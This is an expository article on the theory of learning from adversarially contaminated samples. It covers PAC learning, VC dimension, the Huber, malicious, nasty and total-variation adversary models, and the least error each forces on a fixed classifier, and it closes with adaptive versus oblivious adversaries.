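# Theory of learning under adversarial data contamination

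## Learning from samples: the background

The theory of learning under adversarial data contamination studies what an algorithm can learn from a sample when an adversary controls part of it. It draws on theoretical computer science and robust statistics. Its main results are limits on accuracy, algorithms that reach those limits, and evidence that in some cases no fast algorithm can. Each limit is relative to what an algorithm can learn from a clean sample, so this section covers clean samples first.

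Two tasks recur throughout the subject. In *classification*, the algorithm (the "learner") receives points with yes/no labels and must produce a rule for labelling new points. A spam filter trained on hand-sorted messages is an example. In *estimation*, the points have no labels, and the learner must output a quantity that describes their source, most often its mean.

### Classification and the PAC model

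Leslie Valiant proposed the standard model of classification, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the four decades of work that followed.

Suppose each point is a number, such as a patient's temperature, and the correct label is "yes" at or above some cut-off that the learner does not know. Each cut-off gives one candidate rule. The set of candidate rules is the *concept class*, which the learner knows in advance. The learner receives points drawn independently from some probability distribution D, each with its correct label. The *error* of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new point from D.

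A finite number of temperatures cannot determine the cut-off exactly, and with bad luck all the patients in the sample may have nearly the same temperature. Valiant's definition therefore has two tolerances, ε for the error and δ for the probability of an unlucky sample. A learner PAC-learns the class if, given a large enough sample, it outputs a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every distribution D, every true rule in the class, and every ε and δ. The probability 1 − δ is the *confidence*, and the number of examples required is the *sample size* n, or sample complexity.

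The obvious learner, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. On clean temperatures, any cut-off between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" makes no mistakes on the sample. We can bound the error of such a cut-off using two stretches of temperature, one just above the true cut-off and one just below it, each with probability ε under D. If the sample has a point in each stretch, the learned cut-off lies between those two points and its error is at most ε. A sample of n points misses a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn), so the chance of missing at least one is at most 2e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/ε. For 5% error with 99% confidence, 106 examples are enough, whatever D is.

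### VC dimension and the sample size

Similar reasoning works for any finite class. A rule with error above ε agrees with n clean examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Summing this bound over all the rules in a class C shows that n = (ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for any learner that fits the sample perfectly. The formula gives no finite bound for the temperature example, which has infinitely many cut-offs, even though 106 examples were enough there. The number of examples needed depends instead on how many different ways the class can label a set of points.

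The *VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, measures this. A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can produce every possible pattern of labels on them, and the VC dimension V is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For cut-offs, V = 1. They shatter any single point but never two, because no cut-off labels the lower point "yes" and the higher one "no". For intervals, which label "yes" everything between two end points, V = 2, because they cannot label three points "yes", "no", "yes" in order. For half-spaces, which divide d-dimensional space in two with a flat boundary, V = d + 1.

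*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states the two classical bounds. Any learner that perfectly fits a clean sample succeeds with order (V log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. No learner can succeed on every distribution with fewer than order (V + log(1/δ))/ε. The V/ε term in the lower bound comes from a distribution on V points that the class shatters, with nearly all the probability on one point and a small multiple of ε spread over the rest. The learner cannot infer one rare point's label from the others, so it can only guess at those it has not seen, and seeing half of them takes order V/ε draws.

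The two bounds differ by a factor of log(1/ε), and for decades nobody knew which was right. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the gap with an algorithm that matches the lower bound. ERM requires the extra logarithmic factor for some classes and distributions, as *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) recounts. The simplest known remedy is in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, where Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) split the sample into three equal blocks, fit one rule perfectly to each and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong at a point only where at least two of the three rules are wrong. They prove that the mistakes of independently trained rules overlap very little, so the vote has error of order (V + log(1/δ))/n. The constant in their theorem is 10⁷, so the theorem describes how the error shrinks but is no guide to practical sample sizes.

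All of this assumes that some rule in the class fits the labels perfectly. Without that assumption, the benchmark is the best rule in the class, and ε measures the *excess error*, the amount by which the learner does worse than the benchmark. The sample size then rises to order (V + log(1/δ))/ε², which ERM achieves. The square appears because, as in opinion polls, small differences are hard to detect, and telling a rule with 31% error from one with 30% takes on the order of 10,000 examples rather than 100. Removing randomness from the labels does not help in general. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, describe an earlier result that for every V, some class needs order V/ε² examples even when a fixed rule outside the class determines every label. Corrupted labels often fit no rule in the class, so the 1/ε²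 rate is common in work on contamination.

### Output, running time and the distribution

A *proper* learner must output a rule from the concept class, while an *improper* learner may output any rule that a computer can evaluate quickly. The majority vote of three rules from the class can be improper. For example, the majority vote of the intervals from 0 to 10, from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10 labels two separate stretches "yes", which no single interval can do. In several problems, this extra freedom lets improper learners use a smaller sample or run faster.

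Running time is a separate matter from sample size. With unlimited computation, a learner can try every rule in a finite class C and keep one that fits. The number of examples it needs grows only with ln|C|, roughly the length of a description of one rule. As Servedio points out, a polynomial number of examples is therefore enough to learn anything that a Boolean circuit of polynomial size can compute. But the search may take exponential time. An *efficient* learner must finish in polynomial time, within a fixed power of quantities such as the number of coordinates d and 1/ε.

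Wrong labels can make an easy search computationally hard. A monotone conjunction is a rule of the form "yes if attributes 2 and 5 are both present". On clean data, a learner can find one that fits the sample by starting with the conjunction of all d attributes and removing each one that is absent from some "yes" example. A single false "yes" can make this procedure remove an attribute that belongs in the rule. Finding the conjunction with the fewest mistakes on an arbitrarily labelled sample is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also give polynomial-time methods for a large family of problems with no known fast solution.

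Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents Dana Angluin and Philip Laird's proof, which starts with any network of vertices and edges and assigns one attribute to each vertex. The sample contains a "yes" example for each vertex, lacking only that vertex's attribute, and d + 1 copies of a "no" example for each edge, lacking the attributes of the edge's two ends. Some conjunction makes at most k mistakes on this sample exactly when some set of k vertices touches every edge, and finding such a set is a classic NP-hard problem. Diochnos adds that the hardness applies to ERM, not to learning as such. When labels flip at random, a different algorithm, which uses statistics about each attribute, still learns conjunctions in polynomial time. Other work avoids the difficulty by assuming an *ERM oracle*, a subroutine that returns the rule with the fewest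 mistakes.

For many problems, researchers have neither a fast algorithm nor a proof of NP-hardness, so they study a restricted kind of algorithm about which they can prove more. A *statistical query (SQ) algorithm* submits a function of one example and a tolerance τ, and receives the function's average over the data distribution to within τ. It has no access to individual examples. About 1/τ² real examples are enough to answer one query. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) explains this for general distributions, so the definition covers estimation as well as classification.

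Most known learning methods have an SQ version, so a lower bound against SQ algorithms is evidence, though not proof, that a problem is hard. The standard counterexample is parity, a rule that answers "yes" when an odd number of the coordinates in some secret subset equal 1. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, shows that no efficient SQ algorithm learns parities, because the 2^d possible rules are uncorrelated with one another under the uniform distribution and each query can rule out only a few. Gaussian elimination, however, learns them quickly from clean examples by treating each example as a linear equation. It fails once some labels are wrong, and Diochnos lists efficient learning of parities under random label flips as a central open problem that most experts believe to be hard.

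The last distinction concerns the distribution D. Valiant's definition is *distribution-independent*, meaning the learner must succeed on every distribution of points. In *fixed-distribution* learning, it must succeed only on a particular one, typically the uniform or the normal distribution, or on a limited family. This can make a large difference to the running time, as with rules that join polynomially many conjunctions with "or". Under the uniform distribution on strings of d bits, a conjunction of t conditions holds with probability only 2^(−t), so a learner can ignore the long ones and run in time about d^(log(d/ε)). For arbitrary distributions, the fastest algorithm in Servedio's survey takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of d. Knowing the distribution also helps when data may be corrupt, since the learner can check whether the points look as they should.

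### Estimating a mean

In the mean estimation problem, the learner receives n points with d coordinates each and estimates the mean of their distribution. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, measures the error as the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean. If the points come from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, each coordinate of the sample average has variance 1/n. The squared errors of the d coordinates add up to about d/n, so the distance is about √(d/n), and reaching an error of ε takes about d/ε² points. The sample average achieves the same rate for any distribution whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, and with clean data no estimator improves on this rate by more than a constant factor.

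Work on contamination also needs a measure of how close two distributions are. Their *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1, and the distance between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.1 is about 0.04. If the distance is small, changing a correspondingly small fraction of a sample from one distribution can turn it into a sample from the other.

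### What a little corruption does

A single bad point can move the average by any amount. Suppose 100 temperature readings average 37 degrees. Changing one of them from 37 to 10,037 raises the average to 137 but barely moves the median. For normally distributed numbers, Kamath gives the median's error as order 1/√n + η, where n is the sample size and η is the *corruption rate*, the fraction of the sample that the adversary controls.

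In classification, the error rate cannot exceed 1, but a few false labels still do damage out of proportion to their number. Suppose 1,000 points are spaced evenly between 0 and 1 and the true cut-off is 0.5, so that 100 of them fall between 0.5 and 0.6. An adversary changes the labels of the highest 51 of those 100 from "yes" to "no". The true cut-off now makes 51 mistakes on the sample, while a cut-off at 0.6 makes 49, the fewest possible. ERM therefore returns 0.6 and mislabels a tenth of all new points, although only about a twentieth of the labels were false. Diochnos derives the same two-to-one ratio for a richer class, the rules that depend only on how many 1s a string of bits contains.

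A larger sample would not have helped, because the number of examples the adversary controls grows in proportion. Under contamination, only the excess error ε shrinks as n increases, and the rest of the error depends on η. This remainder is proportional to η for the median and about 2η for ERM in the cut-off example. The open questions are how fast it must grow with η for the best possible learner, and whether a polynomial-time learner can do as well.

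## What the adversary is allowed to change

In the cut-off example, 51 false labels misled ERM because the adversary placed them all next to the boundary. The same number scattered at random over the 1,000 points would hardly have moved the learned cut-off. The damage therefore depends on what the adversary may do with its share of the sample and what it knows when it acts, as well as on the corruption rate η. Statisticians and learning theorists have defined several adversaries that differ on these points.

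In the procedures below, D is the distribution of clean examples and n is the sample size. An example is a point with its correct label in classification, and just a point in estimation. The learner's error is always defined with respect to D, however the adversary changes the sample.

### The procedures

Huber contamination, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, is the simplest.

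1. The adversary chooses a distribution E of outliers.
2. For each of the n examples, toss a coin that lands heads with probability η.
3. On tails, draw the example from D. On heads, draw it from E.

The learner receives independent draws from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηE.

Contamination within total variation η gives the adversary more freedom, but it still has to commit before any data exist.

1. The adversary chooses a distribution D′ whose total variation distance from D is at most η.
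2. Draw n examples independently from D′.

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* describes the same adversary as one that removes probability mass η from any part of D and adds the same amount elsewhere.

Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, builds the sample one example at a time.

1. Draw a clean example from D.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability η.
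3. On tails, keep the example. On heads, the adversary replaces it with any point and any label. It knows the earlier examples but not the later ones.
4. Repeat until there are n examples.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also defines *strong* malicious noise, in which the adversary sees all n clean examples and all n coin tosses before replacing any examples.

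Nasty noise comes from Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*.

1. Draw n clean examples from D.
2. The adversary inspects all of them. It also knows D, the true rule and the learning algorithm.
3. It picks the examples to corrupt. Their number must follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of the η coin.
4. It replaces each of them with any example it likes.

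Some adversaries can only add points or only delete them. Huber contamination is the add-only model in which the adversary commits in advance. In the add-only model with the sample in view:

1. Draw (1 − η)n clean examples.
2. The adversary inspects them and adds ηn examples of its own.
3. Shuffle the result.

The delete-only adversary that commits in advance works on the distribution:

1. The adversary marks a set of possible examples that has probability η under D.
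2. Draw n examples from D, skipping any in the marked set.

With the sample in view, it works on the data:

1. Draw n clean examples.
2. The adversary inspects them and removes ηn. The learner receives the rest.

These models differ on four questions. In the table, "by type" means that the adversary can target a kind of example, such as all records from one clinic, but cannot choose individual examples.

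| Model | Alters points as well as labels? | Removes clean data of its choice? | Chooses which examples to corrupt? | Sees the sample first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | yes | no | no | no |
| Delete-only, in advance | no | yes | by type | no |
| Total variation | yes | yes | by type | no |
| Malicious | yes | no | no | earlier examples only |
| Strong malicious; add-only with the sample in view | yes | no | no | yes |
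| Delete-only with the sample in view | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nasty | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Adversaries that can change labels but not points form a separate family, which a later section covers.

### The order of strength

One adversary is at least as strong as another if it can imitate it, meaning that it can produce samples with exactly the same distribution. Any guarantee against the stronger adversary then holds against the weaker one too. Writing "≤" for "is no stronger than", the models form two chains:

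- Huber ≤ malicious ≤ strong malicious ≤ nasty
- Huber ≤ total variation ≤ nasty

Three short arguments prove the first chain. A malicious adversary can imitate Huber's by drawing from E whenever the coin lands heads, as Blanc and colleagues show. A strong malicious adversary can imitate an ordinary one by ignoring what it knows about later examples. A nasty adversary can imitate a strong malicious one by tossing the η-biased coins itself and corrupting only the examples where they land heads, since the number of heads has the required binomial distribution.

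For the second chain, Huber's adversary forms its mixture by removing a fraction η of D evenly and adding ηE, so the mixture lies within total variation η of D. The last inclusion holds because, if D and D′ are within total variation η of each other, we can draw an example from D and one from D′ jointly so that they differ with probability at most η. Given each clean example, the nasty adversary draws its partner from this joint distribution and substitutes it if the two differ. If this uses fewer corruptions than the binomial count requires, the adversary makes up the difference by replacing some examples with themselves.

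Adversaries that can only delete are weaker than these. Deleting a set of probability η before the sample is drawn changes D by exactly η in total variation. If the adversary instead deletes ηn points after seeing the sample, the learner can add ηn arbitrary points to what it receives. A nasty adversary with a budget of ηn could have produced the resulting sample, so a learner that withstands that adversary can also handle deletion.

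Malicious noise and total variation contamination are not comparable in this way. A malicious adversary can react to earlier examples, which is impossible with a fixed D′, but it cannot remove a chosen part of D. An adversary that is stronger in this sense is not always harder to beat, as later sections explain.

### A rare group under each adversary

For example, a training set might contain 1,000 patient records, 80 of them from people with a rare disorder. All 80 have the correct label "yes", and the other 920 give no information about that label. The learner labels the disorder by majority vote among the records of people who have it. At η = 10%, the adversary controls about 100 records.

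Under malicious noise, the coin flips select about 100 records from the whole sample, and only about 8 of them belong to the group of 80. The chance of selecting all 80 is 1 in 10⁸⁰, so the adversary cannot delete the group. But it can outnumber the remaining 72 or so by filling its 100 places with false records of the disorder labelled "no".

A Huber adversary gets the same numbers on average by choosing an E made up only of such false records. If the disorder has probability 8% under D, the true records still equal or outnumber the false ones in about one sample in fifty. In strong malicious noise or the matching add-only model, the adversary sees the whole sample first, so it can stop at 73 false records and use the other 27 elsewhere. An ordinary malicious adversary has to allow for true records still to come.

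A nasty adversary can replace all 80 records with ordinary ones and have 20 corruptions left over. To win the vote, it only needs to change 41 of the 80 labels to "no". If the group had 120 records, about 108 true ones would survive malicious noise and outnumber the 100 false ones, but a nasty adversary could still win by changing 61 labels.

The total variation adversary can also delete the group, by choosing a D′ that gives the disorder probability zero. Huber's adversary cannot, because no event can lose more than a fraction η of its probability under the mixture, so the disorder keeps at least 7.2%. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls total variation contamination strictly stronger for this reason. A delete-only adversary can remove the group too, but it cannot plant false labels, so the learner has no evidence about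 the disorder, whereas the other attacks would give it false evidence.

The attacks also differ in how easy they are to detect. Adding enough records to outvote the group's original 80 increases its size to about 172, and a learner with data on how common the disorder is could detect that increase. If a nasty adversary instead changes all 80 labels, the group stays at its usual size and all its records have the same label.

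Deletion is often the mildest form of contamination when estimating a mean. Suppose 80 of 1,000 people score 100 on a test and the rest score 0, so the average is 8. Deleting all 80 high scores lowers the average only to 0, whereas adding a single reading can move it by any amount. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* points out that a deletion can move the average far only if the clean sample already contained extreme values.

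Deletion can still prevent the learner from finding the mean when little is known about D. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of distributions where one value, equal to the mean, has probability η and no other single value has positive probability. With clean data, the learner can wait until some value appears twice and output it. This method fails if the adversary removes every copy of that value, and without further assumptions about D, the remaining points need not determine the mean.

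### Three names for one adversary

"Nasty noise" in learning theory and "strong contamination" in the estimation literature are names for the same adversary, as Blanc and G. Valiant (2024) point out in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. Some recent work on classification uses "bounded contamination" for nearly the same adversary. Under all three names, the adversary inspects the clean sample, chooses a fraction η of the examples, and replaces them.

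Bshouty and colleagues require the number of corruptions to follow a binomial distribution, while strong contamination allows any number up to ηn. With 1,000 examples and η = 10%, the fixed limit is 100, and the binomial number falls between 81 and 119 in about 95% of samples. The binomial distribution only has to hold across all samples, so the adversary can corrupt more examples in the samples where this does the most harm.

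This difference rarely matters. The binomial number exceeds 130 only about once in a thousand samples, so a learner that withstands a fixed 13% also withstands a binomial 10% almost always. Blanc and colleagues convert one guarantee into the other without raising η, using a learner that takes a large sample of m examples and works on a random n of them. Cutting a binomial adversary back to ηm corruptions changes at most about √m examples on average, and each of these reaches the learner with probability n/m. The extra chance of failure is therefore at most about n/√m. This bound is too crude for practical use, since keeping the extra chance of failure to 1% at n = 1,000 requires ten billion examples.

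### Noise models and poisoning attacks

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by two criteria. In a noise model, chance decides which examples the adversary may tamper with, and the adversary has no budget set in advance. In a poisoning attack, the adversary has a budget and chooses which examples to tamper with. Malicious noise meets both criteria for noise, but Diochnos classes nasty noise, despite its name, as poisoning, along with its label-only version.

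Nasty noise differs from malicious noise mainly in that the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. The number of corrupted examples is random in both models, since the original definition of nasty noise uses a binomial count. Total variation contamination is a borderline case because the corruption is part of how the data are generated, yet the adversary decides which kinds of example to corrupt.

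In practice, these models differ in what access the attacker has. Someone who submits a tenth of the records to a shared database can add false ones but cannot change the rest, which is close to malicious noise. If the other records are public, the attacker can read them first, as in strong malicious noise. Someone who can edit the finished database is a nasty adversary.

### Knowing the corruption rate

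Most guarantees in this field assume that η, or an upper bound on it, is known. The bound usually has to be below one half, because at η = 1/2 the adversary can fill half the sample with draws from another distribution, and the learner cannot tell from the data which half is genuine.

Some algorithms, such as the median and ERM, do not need the value of η, which appears only in their error bounds. Others take a bound on η as an input. For example, the truncated mean does this, and it discards a fixed fraction of the points at each end and averages the rest.

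Suppose 900 of 1,000 readings come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the adversary sets the other 100 to a million. With η set to 5%, the learner discards the 50 lowest and 50 highest readings and averages the rest, which still include 50 false ones, so its estimate is about 55,600. With η set to 10%, the learner discards all the false readings and its estimate is about 0.2 from the true mean. Overestimating η is safer than underestimating it but reduces accuracy, because the learner discards more good data and its error guarantee weakens.

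The learner can find a bound on η from the sample if labels flip independently with probability η < 1/2 and the true rule is in the class. The true rule then disagrees with about a fraction η of the labels, and every other rule is expected to do no better, so the lowest disagreement rate in the class estimates η. Diochnos presents Angluin and Laird's procedure, which tries the bounds 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a larger sample each time. It accepts the first bound that exceeds the lowest disagreement rate by a margin that starts at 1/8 and halves each round. With 1,000 candidate rules and 99% confidence, the first round takes 413 examples. If η is 5%, the lowest disagreement rate would be around 5%, well under the 12.5% threshold for accepting the bound of 1/4.

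This procedure fails against an adversary that chooses which records to corrupt. When the nasty adversary changes all 80 labels in the rare group, the rule that gets the disorder wrong fits the sample perfectly. If that rule is in the class, the lowest disagreement rate is zero, even though 8% of the records are corrupt.

Estimation has the same difficulty. A sample from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 1 may be clean, or it may come from a distribution with mean 0 after about 4% contamination in total variation. Implausible values, such as readings of a million, can reveal corruption, but the data cannot rule it out. Against these adversaries, a bound on η has to come from outside the sample, for example from records of who supplied which examples.

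## The error that contamination forces on a fixed classifier

In the rare-disorder example, the adversary won the vote once its false records outnumbered the true ones. Even a tie forces the learner to guess, so the amount of data the adversary must corrupt to create a tie determines how accurate a *fixed classifier* can be. A fixed classifier gives each point a single label, whereas a randomised classifier outputs a probability for each label. For fixed classifiers, the least error that any learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. ERM reaches both limits if it has enough examples and time.

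### Two truths that produce the same data

Servedio recounts that when Valiant introduced malicious noise, he suspected that learning might be possible only at very low corruption rates. Kearns and Li confirmed this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), using the *method of induced distributions*. The method takes two rules, either of which could be the true one, and gives the adversary a strategy for each, so that the learner's data follow the same distribution whichever rule is true. If no classifier is accurate for both rules, the learner must fail on at least one.

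Kearns and Li's proof uses separate sources of "yes" and "no" examples. Diochnos's version uses a single source and needs only two points, u and v, and two rules that agree on u and differ on v. For example, one rule could be "yes if attributes 1 to 9 are all present" and the other "yes if attributes 1 to 10 are all present". Both rules label u "yes" if it has all ten attributes, but they disagree on v if it lacks only the tenth.

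Let ε be the error that the learner has to stay below, and let D give v probability ε and u the remaining 1 − ε. A fixed classifier that mislabels v has error at least ε, so the learner must label v correctly. Whenever the coin lands heads, the adversary inserts v with the wrong label. Each example that the learner receives is then one of three kinds:

- u with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε)
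- v with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε
- v with the wrong label, with probability η

The two labels of v are equally common when η = (1 − η)ε, which rearranges to η = ε/(1 + ε). At that rate, both truths produce the same distribution of samples. A learner that labels v correctly with probability 1 − δ under one truth therefore labels it wrongly with probability 1 − δ under the other.

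For a target error of 10%, this corruption rate is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Out of 1,100 examples, about 100 are false and 1,000 are clean, and the clean ones include about 900 copies of u and 100 of v. The learner sees v about 200 times, half labelled "yes" and half "no". More data would only bring the proportions closer to equal, and neither unlimited computing power nor knowing D, η and the adversary's strategy would help. At corruption rates above 9.1%, the adversary can use its surplus turns to pass on clean examples, so the 10% target remains unachievable.

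The same equation gives the least error for a given corruption rate η. Under the worst distribution, v has probability η/(1 − η), and the adversary can force that much error. This is more than η because the false examples also replace some true ones. The forced error is 11.1% at η = 10% and 33.3% at η = 25%. At η = 1/3 it reaches 50%, which a learner could achieve without any data by tossing a coin for each new point.

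This adversary always inserts the same example, regardless of the rest of the sample. A Huber adversary can do the same, so the limit also applies to Huber contamination. By contrast, if labels flip at random at a rate below one half, the true label is still the majority label at every point, and a large enough sample reveals it.

The method gives a much lower limit for learners that see only "yes" examples, such as Valiant's early algorithm for conjunctions. Kearns and Li take t rules and t points, where each rule labels a different point "no" and the others "yes". The adversary keeps inserting the point that the true rule rejects. The other t − 1 points share probability ε, so all t are equally common when η = (1 − η)ε/(t − 1). The learner must accept at least one point, since rejecting all of them gives an error of ε on "yes" examples, but it cannot tell from the data which one to reject.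 If the "no" examples consist entirely of the point that the true rule rejects, a learner that accepts this point gets all of them wrong.

For conjunctions of d attributes, this argument shows that no learner that uses only "yes" examples can tolerate a corruption rate of ε/(d − 1). With 101 attributes and a target error ε of 10%, that rate is 0.1%. Valiant's algorithm tolerates a rate of order ε/d, so it was already within a constant factor of this limit.

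### Where the second η comes from

Bshouty and colleagues proved that nasty noise raises the limit to 2η. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains their argument, which again uses two rules that differ only at v. This time D gives v probability 2η. The adversary independently reverses the label of each copy of v in the clean sample with probability 1/2. Each example is v with probability 2η, so the adversary changes it with probability η. The number of changes therefore follows the binomial distribution that the model requires.

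Each label of v now appears with probability η, whichever rule is true. A fixed classifier must choose one label for v, and its error is 2η if the true rule gives v the other label. With 1,000 examples and η = 10%, the clean sample contains about 200 copies of v, and the adversary needs to change about 100 of them.

A malicious adversary could not force a tie on the same distribution, because about 180 true labels would remain against at most 100 false ones, much as in the group of 120 patients. Under nasty noise, each corruption both removes a true label from v and adds a false one. The additions contribute one η to the limit of 2η, and the chosen removals contribute the other. Malicious noise also removes true examples, but evenly across the whole sample, so its limit is only slightly above η when η is small.

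This nasty adversary changes only labels, so the limit of 2η also holds for adversaries that cannot alter points. It holds for total variation contamination as well, because the altered examples follow a distribution within η of the clean one, and the adversary could have chosen that distribution in advance.

### ERM reaches both limits

Counting mistakes shows that ERM's error exceeds these limits by at most an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gives the counting argument for nasty noise, and a similar one works for malicious noise.

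Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 examples are corrupt. The true rule is in the class and disagrees with at most those 100, so the rule that ERM chooses makes at most 100 mistakes on the sample. Those mistakes can fall on any of the examples, so in the worst case the rule fits all 100 corrupt examples and makes all its mistakes on the 900 clean ones.

Under malicious noise, the examples that stay clean are chosen at random, so the 900 clean ones are a fair sample from D. A rule that is wrong on 100 of them has an error of about 100/900, or 11.1%. In general, the bound is ηn/((1 − η)n) = η/(1 − η).

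Under nasty noise, the adversary chose which 900 examples to leave, so they may not represent D. The fair sample is the original 1,000, including the 100 examples the adversary deleted. ERM isn't trained on the deleted examples, so its rule may be wrong on all of them. With up to 100 more mistakes on the remaining 900, it can misclassify 200 of the original 1,000, a fraction of 2η. The cut-off example from the first section comes close to this worst case, since ERM fitted every false label and made all its mistakes on examples the adversary left alone.

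The last step is to go from the fair sample to D itself. The adversary influences which rule ERM chooses, so the sample must reliably estimate the error of every rule in the class simultaneously. The sample size given in the first section, of order (V + log(1/δ))/ε², is enough for this, and the error of ERM is then at most the limit plus a term of order ε.

A learner needs less data if we accept a slightly larger multiple of the limit. Blanc bounds every rule's true error by 1 + α times its error on the fair sample, plus ε. For a fixed α such as 0.1, this bound requires on the order of (V log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, about as many as ERM needs on clean data. With α = 0.1 and η = 10%, the guarantee against nasty noise would weaken from 20% + ε to 22% + ε.

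Kearns and Li's original guarantee was further from the limit. They showed that, for finite classes, a rule fitting all but a fraction ε/2 of the sample has error below ε if the corruption rate η is below ε/4. For a target error ε of 10%, this covers corruption rates below 2.5%, while the limit is 9.1%.

None of these guarantees bounds the time needed to find the rule with the fewest mistakes. The search can take exponential time, and Klivans and colleagues point out that ERM is NP-hard for half-spaces, as it is for conjunctions. Polynomial-time learners therefore need other methods, which a later section covers.

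### Sample sizes near the limit

These limits assume unlimited data. When the corruption rate is only just low enough for the target error, the number of examples required becomes very large. *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) proved that, under malicious noise, every learner needs at least order ε/Δ² + V/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is the target error, and Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η is the gap between the highest corruption rate at which that error is achievable and the actual rate η.

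The two-point construction explains the first term. The correct label of v appears with probability (1 − η)ε and the wrong one with probability η, a difference of (1 + ε)Δ. For ε = 10% and η = 9%, these probabilities are 9.1% and 9.0%. In 1,000 examples, the expected counts are 91 correct labels and 90 wrong ones, but the difference between the counts typically varies by about 13 by chance. The expected difference grows in proportion to n and the random variation only in proportion to √n, so the learner needs order ε/Δ² examples to identify the correct label reliably.

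ERM can need considerably more examples than the general lower bound. The conference version of the work, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, shows that ERM requires at least order Vε/Δ² examples when Δ is much smaller than ε. For a class with V = 10 and a target error of 10%, with constants and logarithmic factors ignored, the general lower bound at η = 8% is about 1,800 examples and the one for ERM is about 8,400. At η = 9%, they rise to about 132,000 and 1.2 million.

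The general bound cannot be improved much, because for the class of all labellings of V points, the same work gives a different algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. ERM therefore eventually reaches the optimal error, but sometimes needs more examples than necessary. For nasty noise, Bshouty and colleagues show that a class of finite VC dimension V can be learned to any error ε above 2η from a number of examples polynomial in V, log(1/δ) and 1/(ε − 2η).

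### What the limits assume

Both proofs require the learner to choose one label for v. A randomised classifier that labels v "yes" half the time halves the error in these constructions, to η under nasty noise and η/(2(1 − η)) under malicious noise. Kearns and Li wrote that all their results also hold for randomised classifiers, but this cannot be true of their exact threshold, because tossing a coin at v gives an error of ε/2 under both truths, which meets the target. Tossing the coin once during training and using that label for every copy of v does not help in the same way, because the learner still has the full error half the time.

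The proofs also place a large probability on a single point, but data in which exact repeats are rare, such as photographs, contain no such point. Suppose the two rules disagree on 10,000 equally likely points with a total probability of 20%, instead of on one point with that probability. The learner can fix the label of each of these points in advance by tossing a coin. The resulting classifier is wrong on about half of them whichever rule is true, so its error is about 10%. Blanc proves that, in general, a fixed classifier can do about as well as a randomised one when no point has much probability. This fixed classifier usually lies outside the concept class, however, and ERM gains nothing from having the probability spread over many points. In the cut-off example, the error of ERM was still about 2η even though no point had more than a thousandth of the probability.

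A third assumption is that the learner has no labelled data from a source it can trust. Trusted points without labels would not affect either proof, since D is the same under both truths and the proofs hold even if the learner knows D exactly. But the learner could tell from a single trusted label for v which truth holds. If v has probability 20%, then 21 trusted examples include at least one copy of it with 99% probability. With a large enough trusted sample, the learner can ignore the corrupt data.

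Finally, the class must contain two rules that agree on one point and differ on another. Nearly every class of interest contains such a pair, but a trivial exception is a class made up of one rule and its exact opposite. Each example then agrees with exactly one of the two rules. An adversary who controls less than half the sample cannot make the wrong rule agree with more examples than the true one, so the learner can identify the true rule and make no errors.

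## Does it help the adversary to see the data and choose its victims?

A nasty adversary sees the whole sample before it acts and chooses which examples to corrupt. Seeing the sample gives it almost no advantage against a learner that can collect more data. Choosing the examples helps it little against learners that work for every distribution of points, but can let it defeat polynomial-time learners built for a particular distribution.

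### Seeing the sample first

An adversary that sees the sample before corrupting it is *adaptive*, and one that must fix a corrupted distribution in advance is *oblivious*. Most kinds of corruption come in both forms. For example, nasty noise is the adaptive form of total variation contamination.

Adaptivity matters a lot for some algorithms. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that takes tosses of a fair coin and outputs "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, this happens about 1% of the time. At η = 1%, an oblivious adversary can only bias the coin to between 49% and 51% heads, which leaves the probability of a "yes" at about 1%. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and change at most 50 tosses to reach a multiple of 100, forcing a "yes" every time.

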